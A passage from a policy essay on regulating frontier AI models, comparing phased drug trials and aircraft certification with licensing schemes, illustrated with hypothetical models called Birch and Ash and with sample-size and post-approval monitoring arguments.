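A cautious company might still have acted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had not clearly found a dangerous level of ability, but the company could not rule out that further tests would, so it released the model in 2025 with stronger safeguards. The objection to relying on such caution is that the company making the judgement also loses money by waiting. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that other high-stakes industries, such as drug making, do not leave companies to evaluate their own risks.

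### Phased trials, as for medicines

A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on a few healthy people to see whether it is toxic, and then on patients to learn whether it is safe and works. The regulator can keep it off the market. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the required tests and the veto together give companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to keep the regulator's trust, because they will need approval for their next products too.

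Drug trials also compare people who get the treatment with people who do not. A controlled trial could measure how much more damage a novice could do with the model's help, which Birch's 61 per cent does not show. If 5 per cent of novices could complete an attack alone and 15 per cent could with the model, a trial would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each person spent two weeks on the task, the trial would take nearly 11 person-years of work.

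Medicine is a worse guide to the risks. Drug regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have decades of data on how often they occur. A trial of Birch's model would detect its hacking ability only if someone had thought to test for it. A drug's side effects harm the patient who took it, whereas one user of an AI model can harm thousands of people who never agreed to a trial. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while AI developers and their customers keep changing the model and the tools around it.

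Three phases of two months each would probably catch Ash's email fault, but they would also keep both models from the public until about day 180, when the open-weight rival arrives. Testing after approval is not an easy substitute, because companies tend to neglect it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. The third gate therefore needs a default rule that a model comes off the market if its developer does not supply its monitoring data.

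### Licensing

A licensing law would make it illegal to release a frontier model without permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval to train a model, as well as to publish its weights or offer access to it online. A licence to train would have done little about Birch, because the surprising ability did not exist until training was nearly over.

The same work describes how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacturer's ability to build duplicates of it. An AI model hardly needs the manufacturing certificate, because every copy of its file is identical. This makes the design certificate more important, since a mistake in it reaches every user at once.

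If the licence used the same 50 per cent limit, Birch would fail. The regulator could then demand more tests, better safeguards or further training, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. With a limit of 65 per cent, Birch would get its licence, and nobody would ask why its engineers had been wrong by 21 points. A sealed forecast would reveal that error whatever the limit, so a good licensing law would require one.

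The advantage of licensing is that no domestic developer can opt out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the plan behind the Unicorn story, applies to every company that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in a year. The plan does not license training, but it would let officials halt development or use in an emergency. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A binding law is the better choice once officials know where to set the limits, but a badly chosen limit would apply to the whole industry. Before Congress wrote such numbers into law, a few rounds with volunteers would show how often developers' forecasts are wrong and how long the tests take.
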